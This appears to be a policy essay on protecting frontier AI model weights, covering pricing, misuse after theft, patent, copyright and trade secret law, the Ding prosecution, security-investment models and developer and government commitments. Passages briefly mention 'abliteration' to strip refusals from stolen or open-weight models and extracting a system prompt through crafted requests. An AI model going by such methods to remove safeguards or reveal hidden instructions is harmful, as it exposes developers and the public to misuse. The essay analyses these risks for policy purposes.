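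Prices fit the prediction. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that three leading open-weight models cost between one-sixth and half as much as closed models of comparable ability. On AISI's hacking tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 where both models always succeeded. In another pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, so they don't show whether the developers made or lost money.

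Closed developers nevertheless earn far more than open ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) said in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue. It also claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the attention the model received in 2025. Mozilla estimates that open models receive about 4 percent of AI spending. A lead of a few months therefore seems to be worth a great deal, although some of Anthropic's revenue must come from its sales staff, reputation and other products.

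Some companies publish the weights of one model and keep those of a better one private. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The published model scored 140.8 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150.0, so OpenAI kept its lead while releasing a useful model. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but offers others, including Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

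A company that publishes its weights chooses which model to release and when, and it may gain attention, goodwill and free improvements from outside programmers. A company whose weights are stolen gets neither the choice nor these benefits. Most of the companies that have published their best models were also behind the frontier, so they had less revenue to lose. Their experience is good evidence that a developer could keep selling access to a model after a theft, but it doesn't show how much a leading developer would lose.

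### Why misusers need less

A criminal who wants to break into a company's network needs only enough computing power for the attack. AISI's longest simulated attacks cost about $85 each with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A thief running a stolen model on rented chips would probably pay more per token than a large service does, because the chips would often sit idle, but a criminal group could afford an attack even at ten times the price.

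Criminals don't need many skilled staff either. A stolen model would keep any refusals its developer had trained into it, but well-known methods can remove these from open-weight models and should work on stolen weights too. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", which refers to one such method. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard tests AI systems for weaknesses, told CBS that every open-weight model has a version of this kind.

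Updates and the right to sell the model hardly matter to someone who plans to use it in secret. Criminals who wanted to rent out the stolen model would need customers, but they could find them among people who didn't care where it came from.

A state has its own engineers and computing power, and little to fear from foreign courts. It might need much more computing power to run thousands of copies at once or supply the model to its whole economy. Limits on its access to chips could therefore restrict how widely it used stolen weights, but probably wouldn't stop it from using them for a few important operations.

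When misuse is the concern, AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. There is some evidence that defenders use this time. In 2026, Anthropic gave partners early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. In June, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the model's release, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI helped find many of them.

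A theft gives attackers the same abilities before that work is finished. With a four-month lead and a monthly risk of 5 percent, the chance of a theft before open-weight models catch up is 18 percent. The developer's expected loss is half what that figure suggests, because a theft in the last week of the lead costs it almost nothing. But an attacker may need only a day to do serious damage, so a theft in the last week could be nearly as harmful as one in the first week if defenders still haven't repaired the flaw.

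## Patents, copyright and trade secret law

Access controls make a model harder to copy, and lead time makes a copy less valuable. Legal rights let a developer sue someone who has already copied something. Trade secret law fits model weights better than patents or copyright do, but it doesn't cover several of the ways a rival can catch up.

### What a patent would cover

A patent protects an invention as its owner defines it in numbered statements called claims. A developer could claim a new way of training a neural network, but would struggle to claim the trained weights, because a list of numbers is not an invention. Even if a patent office accepted such a claim, the developer would presumably have to disclose the weights, and a rival could train the model slightly further so that its weights no longer matched the claim.

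American courts have also made it harder to patent uses of AI. Wright, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points to *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, a case about using machine learning to schedule live events and television programmes. A patent claim must describe a concrete improvement in how the AI itself works, not just apply AI to a familiar task. A method that made training cheaper might qualify, but the idea of using a chatbot to draft contracts would not.

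The process is also slow. Wright notes that it can take years and often outlasts the technology's commercial life. This is a strong objection to patenting a single model, which may lead for only a few weeks, but a weaker one for a basic method. Developers still use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, so a patent on such a design can remain relevant for most of its term.

The biggest difficulty with patents may be enforcing them. A company that infringes a patented training method does it inside its own data centre, where the patent's owner can't look. Manufacturers had the same trouble with patents on processes. A researcher at a chemical company told Cohen and colleagues that if a process is "difficult to police, we'll take a second look before patenting." An American patent also doesn't give its owner the right to stop a company from training a model in China.

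### Why companies patent anyway

In the Carnegie Mellon survey, about 24 percent of firms said their main reason for not patenting was that rivals could invent around the patent, and about the same share said it was disclosure. These problems reinforce each other, because a rival can read the patent to learn what it has to avoid.

Even more firms said their main reason for not patenting an invention was the difficulty of showing that it was new. Some of them presumably could not have obtained a patent. This problem could be common in AI, where researchers have published so much that a company's private discovery may closely resemble an old paper.

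Small firms were somewhat more likely than large ones to mention the cost of defending a patent in court, but the correlation with firm size was only −0.18. For the cost of applying, the correlation was −0.11. Neither cost should matter much to Google or OpenAI, but both could deter a start-up with one good training method.

Companies don't patent only to prevent copying. Cohen and colleagues found that companies often wanted to block rivals' related patents, avoid lawsuits or have something to bargain with. Patenting for bargaining was especially common in telecommunications equipment and semiconductors, where one product combines many patentable parts and each company may need to use the others' inventions.

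AI resembles these industries, and what is publicly known about AI developers' patents fits the same pattern. Google holds a US patent on the transformer but does not appear to have sued other developers for using it. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would use its patents only defensively. Such patents are useful if a competitor threatens to sue, but they give the developer no claim against someone who steals a model's weights unless running the model infringes one of the patents.

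### Copyright in weights

Copyright protects original expression, including computer code, so it covers the programs a developer writes to train a model. No court appears to have decided whether it also covers the weights.

The main argument against copyright protection for weights is that no person wrote them. A training algorithm set each number, and no engineer could say why a particular number has its value. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), a case about a picture made by an AI system on its own, an American judge called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the decision to contrast copyright with trade secret law, which doesn't require a human author. Copyright also doesn't protect methods or functions, and training selects the weights purely for how well the model works.

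A developer could reply that people make many creative decisions in training a model, such as choosing the text, writing example answers and deciding how the model should behave. A photographer also owns the copyright in a picture without having placed every dot in it. But a photographer can see roughly what the picture will look like, while an engineer who adds a thousand books to the training data cannot predict how they will change any given weight. The argument against copyright protection therefore looks stronger, at least in the United States.

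Copyright matters most after a leak, because publication ends a trade secret but not a copyright. When the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta used copyright notices to have copies taken down, although no court tested whether it owned a copyright in the weights. Even so, the model remained easy to find. Takedowns might put off casual users, but a criminal group could still get the file from someone who ignored the notices.

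Even if copyright covered weights, it would do little about distillation, because the student model's weights are different numbers. The answers used to train the student have the same authorship problem as the picture in *Thaler*. Providers' terms of use also generally give the customer whatever rights exist in those answers.

### Weights as a trade secret

The United States has a federal trade secret law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and most states have adopted a similar model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. According to Ropes & Gray, both protect information if it has value because others don't know it, others can't readily find it out by proper means, and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register the information, and protection lasts as long as it stays secret and valuable. To win a case, the owner also has to show that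 someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret wrongfully.

The weights of a leading closed model clearly have value because they are secret, since customers who can't run the model themselves pay for access. High training costs don't prove such value, because an expensive model that performs no better than a free one may be worth little as a secret. If open-weight models catch up in four months, the weights could lose much of their value before a trial begins. But both laws also count potential value, and old weights might still reveal how their developer designs its models.

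Outsiders can't readily find out the weights, except for the small part that Carlini and colleagues recovered through ordinary queries. A defendant could have argued that anyone could work out those weights, at least until OpenAI restricted the details its service returned.

A developer that limits and logs access to the weights and has its staff sign confidentiality agreements would probably meet the "reasonable measures" standard, but it can still lose a case through carelessness. Ropes & Gray describe *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, in which a federal court in California held that a man had lost protection for his alleged secrets by entering them into a consumer chatbot whose terms promised no confidentiality. If an engineer pasted training code into such a chatbot, a defendant could make a similar argument.

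Wrongful acquisition includes theft, deception and breach of a duty of confidentiality, so it easily covers copying the weights file without permission. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, wrongful acquisition is enough for liability, so a developer doesn't have to prove that the thief ever ran the model. The developer still has to identify the thief. A later recipient who had no reason to suspect theft is in a much better legal position than the thief.

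| | Weights of a closed model | Training methods | Answers sold to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from secrecy | High until rivals match the model | High until rivals find the method | Little for any one answer |
| Hard to find out properly | Yes | Until someone publishes or rediscovers it | No, since customers receive them |
| Reasonable measures | Access controls, logs and agreements | Agreements with many staff, limits on sharing | Hard to show |
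| Typical wrongful act | Copying the file | Taking code or documents | Possibly, using false accounts |

### What rivals may do

Trade secret law generally allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so theft of training methods is hard to prove. Suppose a developer's engineer joins a competitor, and three months later the competitor releases a model with a similar ability. The engineer may have passed on a secret, or the competitor's own team may already have reached the same result. The two cases look the same from outside, and a developer who sues has to prove that the engineer passed on the secret. Stolen weights are easier to recognise, because two separate training runs wouldn't produce identical weights.

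AI may also make lawful reverse engineering easier. Ropes & Gray warns that information a company has long treated as a trade secret may lose its value if competitors can use AI to reconstruct it.

### Distillation that breaks the terms of use

Distillation is harder to classify. It usually breaks the developer's terms of use, which is grounds for a lawsuit but not automatically theft of a trade secret. Camilla Hrdy, in *Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too*, expects developers to rely on those terms as well as trade secret law.

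A developer must first identify the secret that the copier took. This is difficult because the copier never sees the weights, and the developer willingly sent out the answers without requiring customers to keep them confidential. The hidden reasoning that some models write before answering is a better candidate for a trade secret, because the developer tries to keep it from everyone.

The developer must also show that the copier used improper means. A paying customer who gives a real name and asks ordinary questions looks much like someone lawfully studying a product. An operation with 25,000 fraudulent accounts has a weaker defence, because the law treats deception as improper. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a competitor's public website could be improper, even though anyone could look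 up a single quote. But those quotes reproduced part of the owner's secret database, while a model's answers don't contain any of its weights.

*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts in February 2025, concerned a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its model. The defendant had allegedly extracted it by sending the model carefully worded requests. The law firm Ropes & Gray wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear how courts would treat such prompts. The firm thinks information that someone extracts or reconstructs without authorisation may still support a trade secret claim. No court appears to have ruled on whether distilling a language model is trade secret theft.

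Developers therefore have a good contract claim against a customer who distils their models, an arguable trade secret claim if the customer also lied to get access, and a stronger trade secret claim if the customer extracted hidden reasoning. But the contract binds only people who accepted its terms, so a developer may have no contract claim against a company that buys records of other people's conversations with Claude.

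### How firms respond to stronger law

Trade secret law influences what companies do with their inventions. Png's *Secrecy and Patents* (2017) studied how patenting changed as 44 American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act between 1979 and 2010. If companies treat secrecy as an alternative to patents, they should apply for fewer patents once the law protects secrets better.

Png first built a theoretical model in which a product combines several technologies, and a company chooses whether to patent each one or keep it secret. A rival can sell a competing product only if it invents around all the patents and reverse-engineers all the secrets. Leaving aside the company's head start:

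expected profit = (1 − η) × M − costs of patents and secrecy

Here M is the profit from being the only seller, and η is the chance that the rival gets past every protection. Suppose a product has two patented parts and two secret ones, and the rival has a 50 percent chance of getting past the protection on each. Then η is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. If a stronger law lowers the chance to 40 percent for each secret part, η falls to 4 percent.

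Stronger trade secret law affects patenting in two opposite ways. Companies keep more parts of each product secret, which reduces patents. But some products that weren't worth selling become profitable, and companies patent parts of these new products. Png expected the first effect to come sooner, because a company can decide to keep an existing invention secret faster than it can develop a new product.

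To test this, Png used 7,291 annual observations of 793 listed companies between 1984 and 1999. He scored the strength of each state's trade secret law from 0 to 1, using six features such as whether acquiring a secret was unlawful in itself and how far a court could multiply damages. For each company, he averaged the scores of the states where it had research facilities. Companies could therefore face different changes in the law in the same year, depending on where those facilities were.

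States may have adopted the law for reasons that also affected patenting, which would distort the comparison. To address this, Png used three other model laws that states adopted at around the same time, covering the definition of death, the registration of federal liens and debtors who hide money from their creditors. These laws are unrelated to inventions, but states that favoured standardised laws tended to adopt them all. Png used only the changes in trade secret law that could be predicted from the adoption of these other laws.

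The table shows the estimated effect of an average strengthening of the law. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the law had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

| Years after the change | Change in patent applications | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −38.6% | 0.045 |
| 2 | −33.3% | 0.087 |
| 3 | −24.6% | 0.170 |
| 4 | −13.3% | 0.382 |
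| 5 | −5.8% | 0.621 |

The pattern fits Png's theory that new products gradually make up for the lost patents, but a small or temporary effect might look the same. Even the first-year figure is very uncertain. Its published standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1 to 62 percent fewer patents. Without the three other laws, the estimate was 6.9 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Png prefers the larger estimate because it gives a better account of cause and effect, but notes that it puts less weight on companies with laboratories in California, where many AI developers are based.

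The effect was larger for companies that had higher profit margins, spent more on research, or were in states that enforced noncompete agreements less. Frontier developers fit this description fairly well, at least on research spending, and California generally refuses to enforce noncompetes. So the study gives some reason to expect AI companies to choose secrecy when the law supports it.

Png measured the behavior of the owners of secrets, not of thieves, so his results don't show that stronger laws reduced theft. His model also assumes that a rival must defeat every protection separately, but someone who copies a weights file gets the whole AI model at once.

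Wright reports that trade secret cases rose 25 percent within a year of the federal trade secret law's passage and recently exceeded 1,200 a year. This increase doesn't show whether theft has become more common, because the law gave owners a new way to sue.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-known criminal case over AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, Zhisuan. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

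The files described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. None of the published descriptions mentions model weights. Ding would still have needed a lot of money and engineering to build anything from the documents.

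In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out those seven convictions in August. In his order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Chhabria considered what Ding knew or intended while he was uploading the files. Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, months after the uploads. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone.

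On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years for each trade secret count. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen" theft. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

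The case shows that "reasonable measures" can fall far short of effective ones. The jury accepted that Google's files were trade secrets, even though Google's precautions had not stopped an engineer from copying them to a personal account for about a year. The case also shows how slow the law is, since more than four years passed between the first upload and the sentence, long enough for several generations of frontier models to appear.

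### xAI's lawsuits

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025. It claimed that eight former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. xAI also had not described the former employees using its secrets after they joined OpenAI.

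The revised complaint focused on a presentation that an xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted to learn about the reinforcement learning and other late training stages behind Grok 4. CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Lin rejected this version in June and barred xAI from bringing the claim again. She considered it routine to ask job candidates about their past work, and thought a ruling for xAI could expose any employer who did so to a lawsuit. OpenAI has said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI's separate lawsuit against Li was still open in June, and he denied wrongdoing.

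The reported claims involve source code and training methods, not weights. They suggest that a developer has a better chance against a former employee who took files than against that employee's new employer. To win against the new employer, the developer needs evidence that the employer encouraged the theft, or knew about it and used the secrets. Finding the stolen weights on the rival's servers might provide that evidence, but the developer would first need enough evidence to persuade a court to order a search.

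### Whom the law reaches

The law is most likely to deter employees. An engineer in California has a career, savings and freedom to lose, and the company knows who the engineer is. Even Ding's short sentence came with a criminal record. Insiders can reach the weights without breaking in, so deterring them also reduces the risk of misuse. But someone who plans to leave the country for good has less to fear.

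The law also deters domestic rivals to some extent. If a theft was wilful and malicious, a federal court can award up to three times the ordinary damages. If ordinary damages equal the thief's gain, theft would still be profitable on average, even with tripled damages, when the chance of losing in court is below one in three. Legal costs, possible prison terms for managers and damage to the company's reputation make theft less attractive than this calculation suggests. Suing is also risky for the developer because, as Wright points out, the exchange of evidence before trial may expose the secret.

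These penalties apply only after the weights are stolen. A court can order a thief to delete them, but it can't easily check that no copy remains. Damages go to the developer, not to a hospital that someone attacks with the stolen model. Trade secret law also lets an owner protect its secrets badly and accept the loss, so any duty to secure a dangerous model has to come from other legislation.

Lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when those who steal trade secrets, or benefit from the theft, are overseas, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The United States has therefore begun imposing sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The first targets, in February 2026, were a Russian national, his company Operation Zero and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates,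 according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies over the Google files. One was MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that the department accused of providing Zhisuan's early funding. MiraclePlus denied having invested and said it was trying to have the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The sanctions may freeze American assets and restrict banking, which matters to a company that deals with foreign investors. They could make such investors more careful about a founder who boasts of knowing a former employer's technology.

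Sanctions are much less effective against a government. China's commerce ministry denied that the country's AI progress had anything to do with stolen secrets and promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response. An intelligence service that keeps a stolen model for its own operations has no product for the US government to block, and the developer may never learn who stole the model.

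## How much security each view calls for

A developer can win a trade secret case with security that would not keep out an intelligence service. Whether it should invest in more security depends on which loss it most wants to avoid and whether it considers losses to other people as well as its own.

### Turning each view into a plan

A developer that thinks secrecy decides who profits would aim for SL4, and for SL5 as soon as it becomes possible. It would divide its research into compartments, avoid running its best models in rented data centres, and accept that these measures would slow its work.

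A developer that relies on lead time has less to lose from theft as its weights age. If it has a four-month lead, a theft just before launch threatens all four months of profit, while a theft three months later threatens only one. It should therefore guard unreleased models most closely, and can move an old model to cheaper data centres once the successor is on sale. It would also weigh security against speed. If the model earns $100 million a month, cutting the monthly risk of theft from 5 to 1 percent is worth about $30 million over the four months, while extending the lead by two weeks would be worth $50 million. Even so, the developer can't cut back its search for hidden intruders.

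A developer that expects to protect itself in court needs evidence more than barriers. It needs logs of who opened which files, a list of what it considers secret, and signed agreements with staff and suppliers. It should also stop new employees from bringing in a former employer's files, since it could easily be the defendant in a later case. Security far beyond this adds little to a legal claim, as Linwei Ding's conviction suggests.

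If misuse is the concern, the security a model needs depends on the harm it could do, regardless of how much revenue it brings in. A model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen needs strong protection even if it earns almost nothing. A best-selling model that only writes advertisements needs much less. The developer can also delete every copy of a model it no longer sells, which costs very little.

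| Main concern | Security level | What to guard most closely | When to relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping secrets | SL4, then SL5 | Weights and methods | When rivals make the same discovery |
| Staying ahead | Probably SL2 or SL3 | Unreleased models | When the successor goes on sale |
| Winning in court | SL2 or SL3, with good records | Anything the company might sue over | When the information becomes public |
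| Preventing misuse | Depends on the capability | The most dangerous models | When the danger has passed or others have the same capability |

### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known economic model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm with one set of information to protect, and describe its situation with a few quantities:

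- λ is the money the firm loses if a breach occurs.
- t is the probability that someone attacks.
- v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.
- z is the firm's extra spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

They write L for t × λ, so the expected loss without extra spending is v × L. They assume that more spending always lowers the chance of a breach, that each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and that no finite amount lowers it to zero. The firm's net benefit from spending z is:

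[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If S′ is the rate at which S changes as spending rises (a negative number), the best amount z* satisfies:

−S′(z*, v) × L = 1

To get further, Gordon and Loeb had to choose particular formulas for S. They studied two families, v ÷ (αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where higher values of α and β mean that security spending works better. In both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss.

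Suppose a developer has a 20 percent chance of losing $2 billion through theft of its weights. Its expected loss is $400 million, so it should spend no more than about $147 million on extra security. The right amount may be much lower. In the first family with β = 1, it is √(H × expected loss) − H, where H is the spending needed to halve the risk, or zero if the result is negative.

| Cost of halving the risk | Best spending | Remaining risk |
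|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $53 million | 3% |
| $100 million | $100 million | 10% |
| $200 million | $83 million | 14% |
| $400 million or more | Nothing | 20% |

The developer spends the most on security when security is moderately expensive. When it is cheap, a modest budget removes most of the risk, and when it is very expensive, accepting the risk costs less than reducing it.

The second family similarly suggests that spending to stop attackers who are almost certain to succeed may not be worthwhile. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success before the spending is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. A profit-seeking developer might therefore defend itself against criminals and make no serious attempt to stop a major state.

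### Why the ceiling can be too low

Gordon and Loeb didn't claim that the 37 percent limit holds for every formula. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. He looked at a firm that can remove the risk completely by spending an amount b:

S(z, v) = v × (1 − z/b)^k, for spending below b

When k is only slightly above 2, the best amount to spend can be close to half the expected loss. In the developer's case, it would be about $200 million, which would cut the risk from 20 to 5 percent. Willemson then changed the formula at high levels of spending so that some risk always remains, as Gordon and Loeb require. This change did not affect the best amount to spend.

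He also showed that the limit can approach 100 percent as k falls towards 1. This breaks one of their technical conditions, that the curve's second derivative has no sudden jumps, but Willemson sees no economic reason for that condition. With k close to 1, each dollar removes about the same amount of risk until almost none is left, so there is little reason to stop early. Nobody knows which formula best describes the security of model weights. The 37 percent figure is therefore a useful warning against assuming that a firm should spend its whole expected loss, but it does not hold in every case.

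Large indivisible costs also raise the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can add security a little at a time, which is reasonable for staff training but not for purpose-built SL5 hardware. A fixed cost of $100 million would raise the ceiling in the example from $147 million to $247 million, but it could also make the project not worth doing. In the row of the table where halving the risk costs $100 million, the developer saves $200 million in expected losses, a net gain of $100 million. If it also faced a fixed cost above $100 million, it would do better to spend nothing.

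Attackers respond to defences, but Gordon and Loeb keep the probability of attack fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) includes an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits. The defender's best spending can then be as high as the entire potential loss, because enough security may persuade the attacker not to try. It can also drop suddenly from that amount to nothing as the system's initial vulnerability changes. This analysis probably describes frontier developers' problem better, because their attackers choose their targets, although a state may value the weights for reasons that are hard to put in dollars.

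The original Gordon-Loeb model is also static. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) points out that it holds the size of the loss and the other main quantities constant. But a developer's potential loss from the theft of a frontier model can shrink within months as competitors catch up.

### Harm to other people

Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume the firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. Few people would think that way about a loss that could destroy the company, let alone about a biological attack.

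Even without catastrophes, a firm will underspend on security if other people bear part of the damage. The best amount for society can be found by adding the expected harm to others to L and solving the same equation. The table does this for a developer that faces a 20 percent risk of theft and can halve it for $100 million.

| | Developer's potential loss | Harm to others | Best for the developer | Best for society |
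|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | $2 billion | $8 billion | $100 million | $347 million |
| Same model after rivals catch up | $200 million | $8 billion | Nothing | $305 million |

If the developer spent $347 million on security for the new model, it would reduce its own expected loss by only about $311 million, leaving it roughly $37 million worse off than if it had spent nothing. Its owners would have to be willing to accept that loss, and a competitor that didn't spend as much could charge lower prices.

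The second row is more worrying because a short lead gives the developer less reason to protect the weights but hardly changes society's reason to protect them. The harm to others stays at $8 billion because the example assumes that nobody has fixed the weaknesses the model can exploit, and that the models that have caught up with it commercially lack its dangerous ability.

A government could reduce this gap by making developers liable for the harm, helping to pay for security, or setting a minimum standard. Liability works badly if nobody can trace an attack back to a stolen model, or if the damage is more than the company is worth. A minimum standard doesn't depend on tracing the harm, but someone has to check that developers meet it.

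### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy also included a commitment to pause development. A February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

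The table summarises the security parts of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's own standard, distinct from RAND's SL3.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
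| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, with controls on every insider |

Anthropic recommends SL4 for everyone but doesn't promise to reach it alone. It argues that if one company paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a better argument against pausing than against committing to stronger security, because SL4 would protect Anthropic's weights even if nobody else adopted it. But the benefit to society would be smaller if an attacker could steal an equally capable model from a competitor.

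Even the recommended level, SL4, may fall short of Anthropic's aim. For models that automate research, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft won't significantly help even users backed by the most capable states. RAND designed SL4 to stop standard state operations, but not top-priority ones. However, Anthropic says the necessary level depends on which attackers remain outside a credible system of safety rules, so it might ask for more security in practice.

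In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state (Anthropic, 2026). Before that, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as organised criminals, so someone who assumed from the names that the two standards matched could overestimate Anthropic's protection against its own staff.

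Within those limits, the measures are substantial. In 2024, Anthropic said it planned to give staff only temporary access to the weights, and only with another employee's approval. It also planned to plant fake weights files as traps and search its offices for listening devices. But a published plan doesn't show how well these measures work.

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on its models, with some details removed. It also publishes security roadmaps and grades its own progress against them, though it describes the goals as public targets, not hard commitments. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. Outside review suits security well because a reviewer can examine weaknesses that the company shouldn't publish. But readers still have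 to trust the reviewer, and reviewing a report doesn't test the company's defenses as an attempted break-in would.

Other developers' policies are generally vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could promise much more by adopting commitments that other companies have already made.

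These scores measure written commitments on many kinds of risk, not the quality of anyone's security, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The more useful finding is that companies often leave themselves room to choose. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, so an outsider can't easily show that a company has broken its commitments. Several also measure risk partly by comparison with competitors. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

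Specific standards would make security promises easier to check. If a developer said it met RAND's SL3 standard, an auditor could check each control. The result would still depend on how thorough the auditor was, but the company couldn't choose its own definition of good security afterwards.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and for the physical equipment that holds them. The Act applies to any company that sells such models in the EU, including the leading American developers. Unlike trade secret law, it makes protecting the model a duty to the public, so a company can't stop protecting the weights just because it no longer considers them valuable.

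"Adequate" is vague, but a voluntary Code of Practice supplements the Act with more detailed guidance for companies. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Code demands extensive cybersecurity measures. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues worry, however, that the EU gives companies a lot of discretion and that regulators may lack the expertise and money to supervise them. A regulator that can't afford specialists may have to accept a developer's own account of its security.

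Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size makes little difference to a company deciding whether to spend $100 million on security. Penalising broken promises may also encourage companies to promise less, unless the law sets a minimum.

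### The dispute over state-proof security

Besides the disagreement among security experts about whether SL5 is achievable, there is a separate argument about whether developers should try.

Supporters mainly worry about misuse. A state that stole a model could use it for cyberattacks or pass it to others. Sceptics reply that a capable state will have something similar within months anyway, by building it or downloading an open-weight model. This reply is strong if the stolen model is only slightly better than what anyone can get. It is weaker if the model can find serious software flaws that defenders need those months to repair, or if the developer has kept it private because it is dangerous.

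A short lead could also become more valuable. If AI systems doubled the speed of AI research, a four-month lead would contain as much progress as eight months does now. Developers would then have more to lose, but could not build SL5 quickly enough. Supporters of SL5 therefore want to start work on it before anyone can be sure it will be necessary. The sensible compromise may be to fund the research now and decide later how widely to use the results. Anthropic has plans of this kind, including "moonshot" projects to explore unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers.

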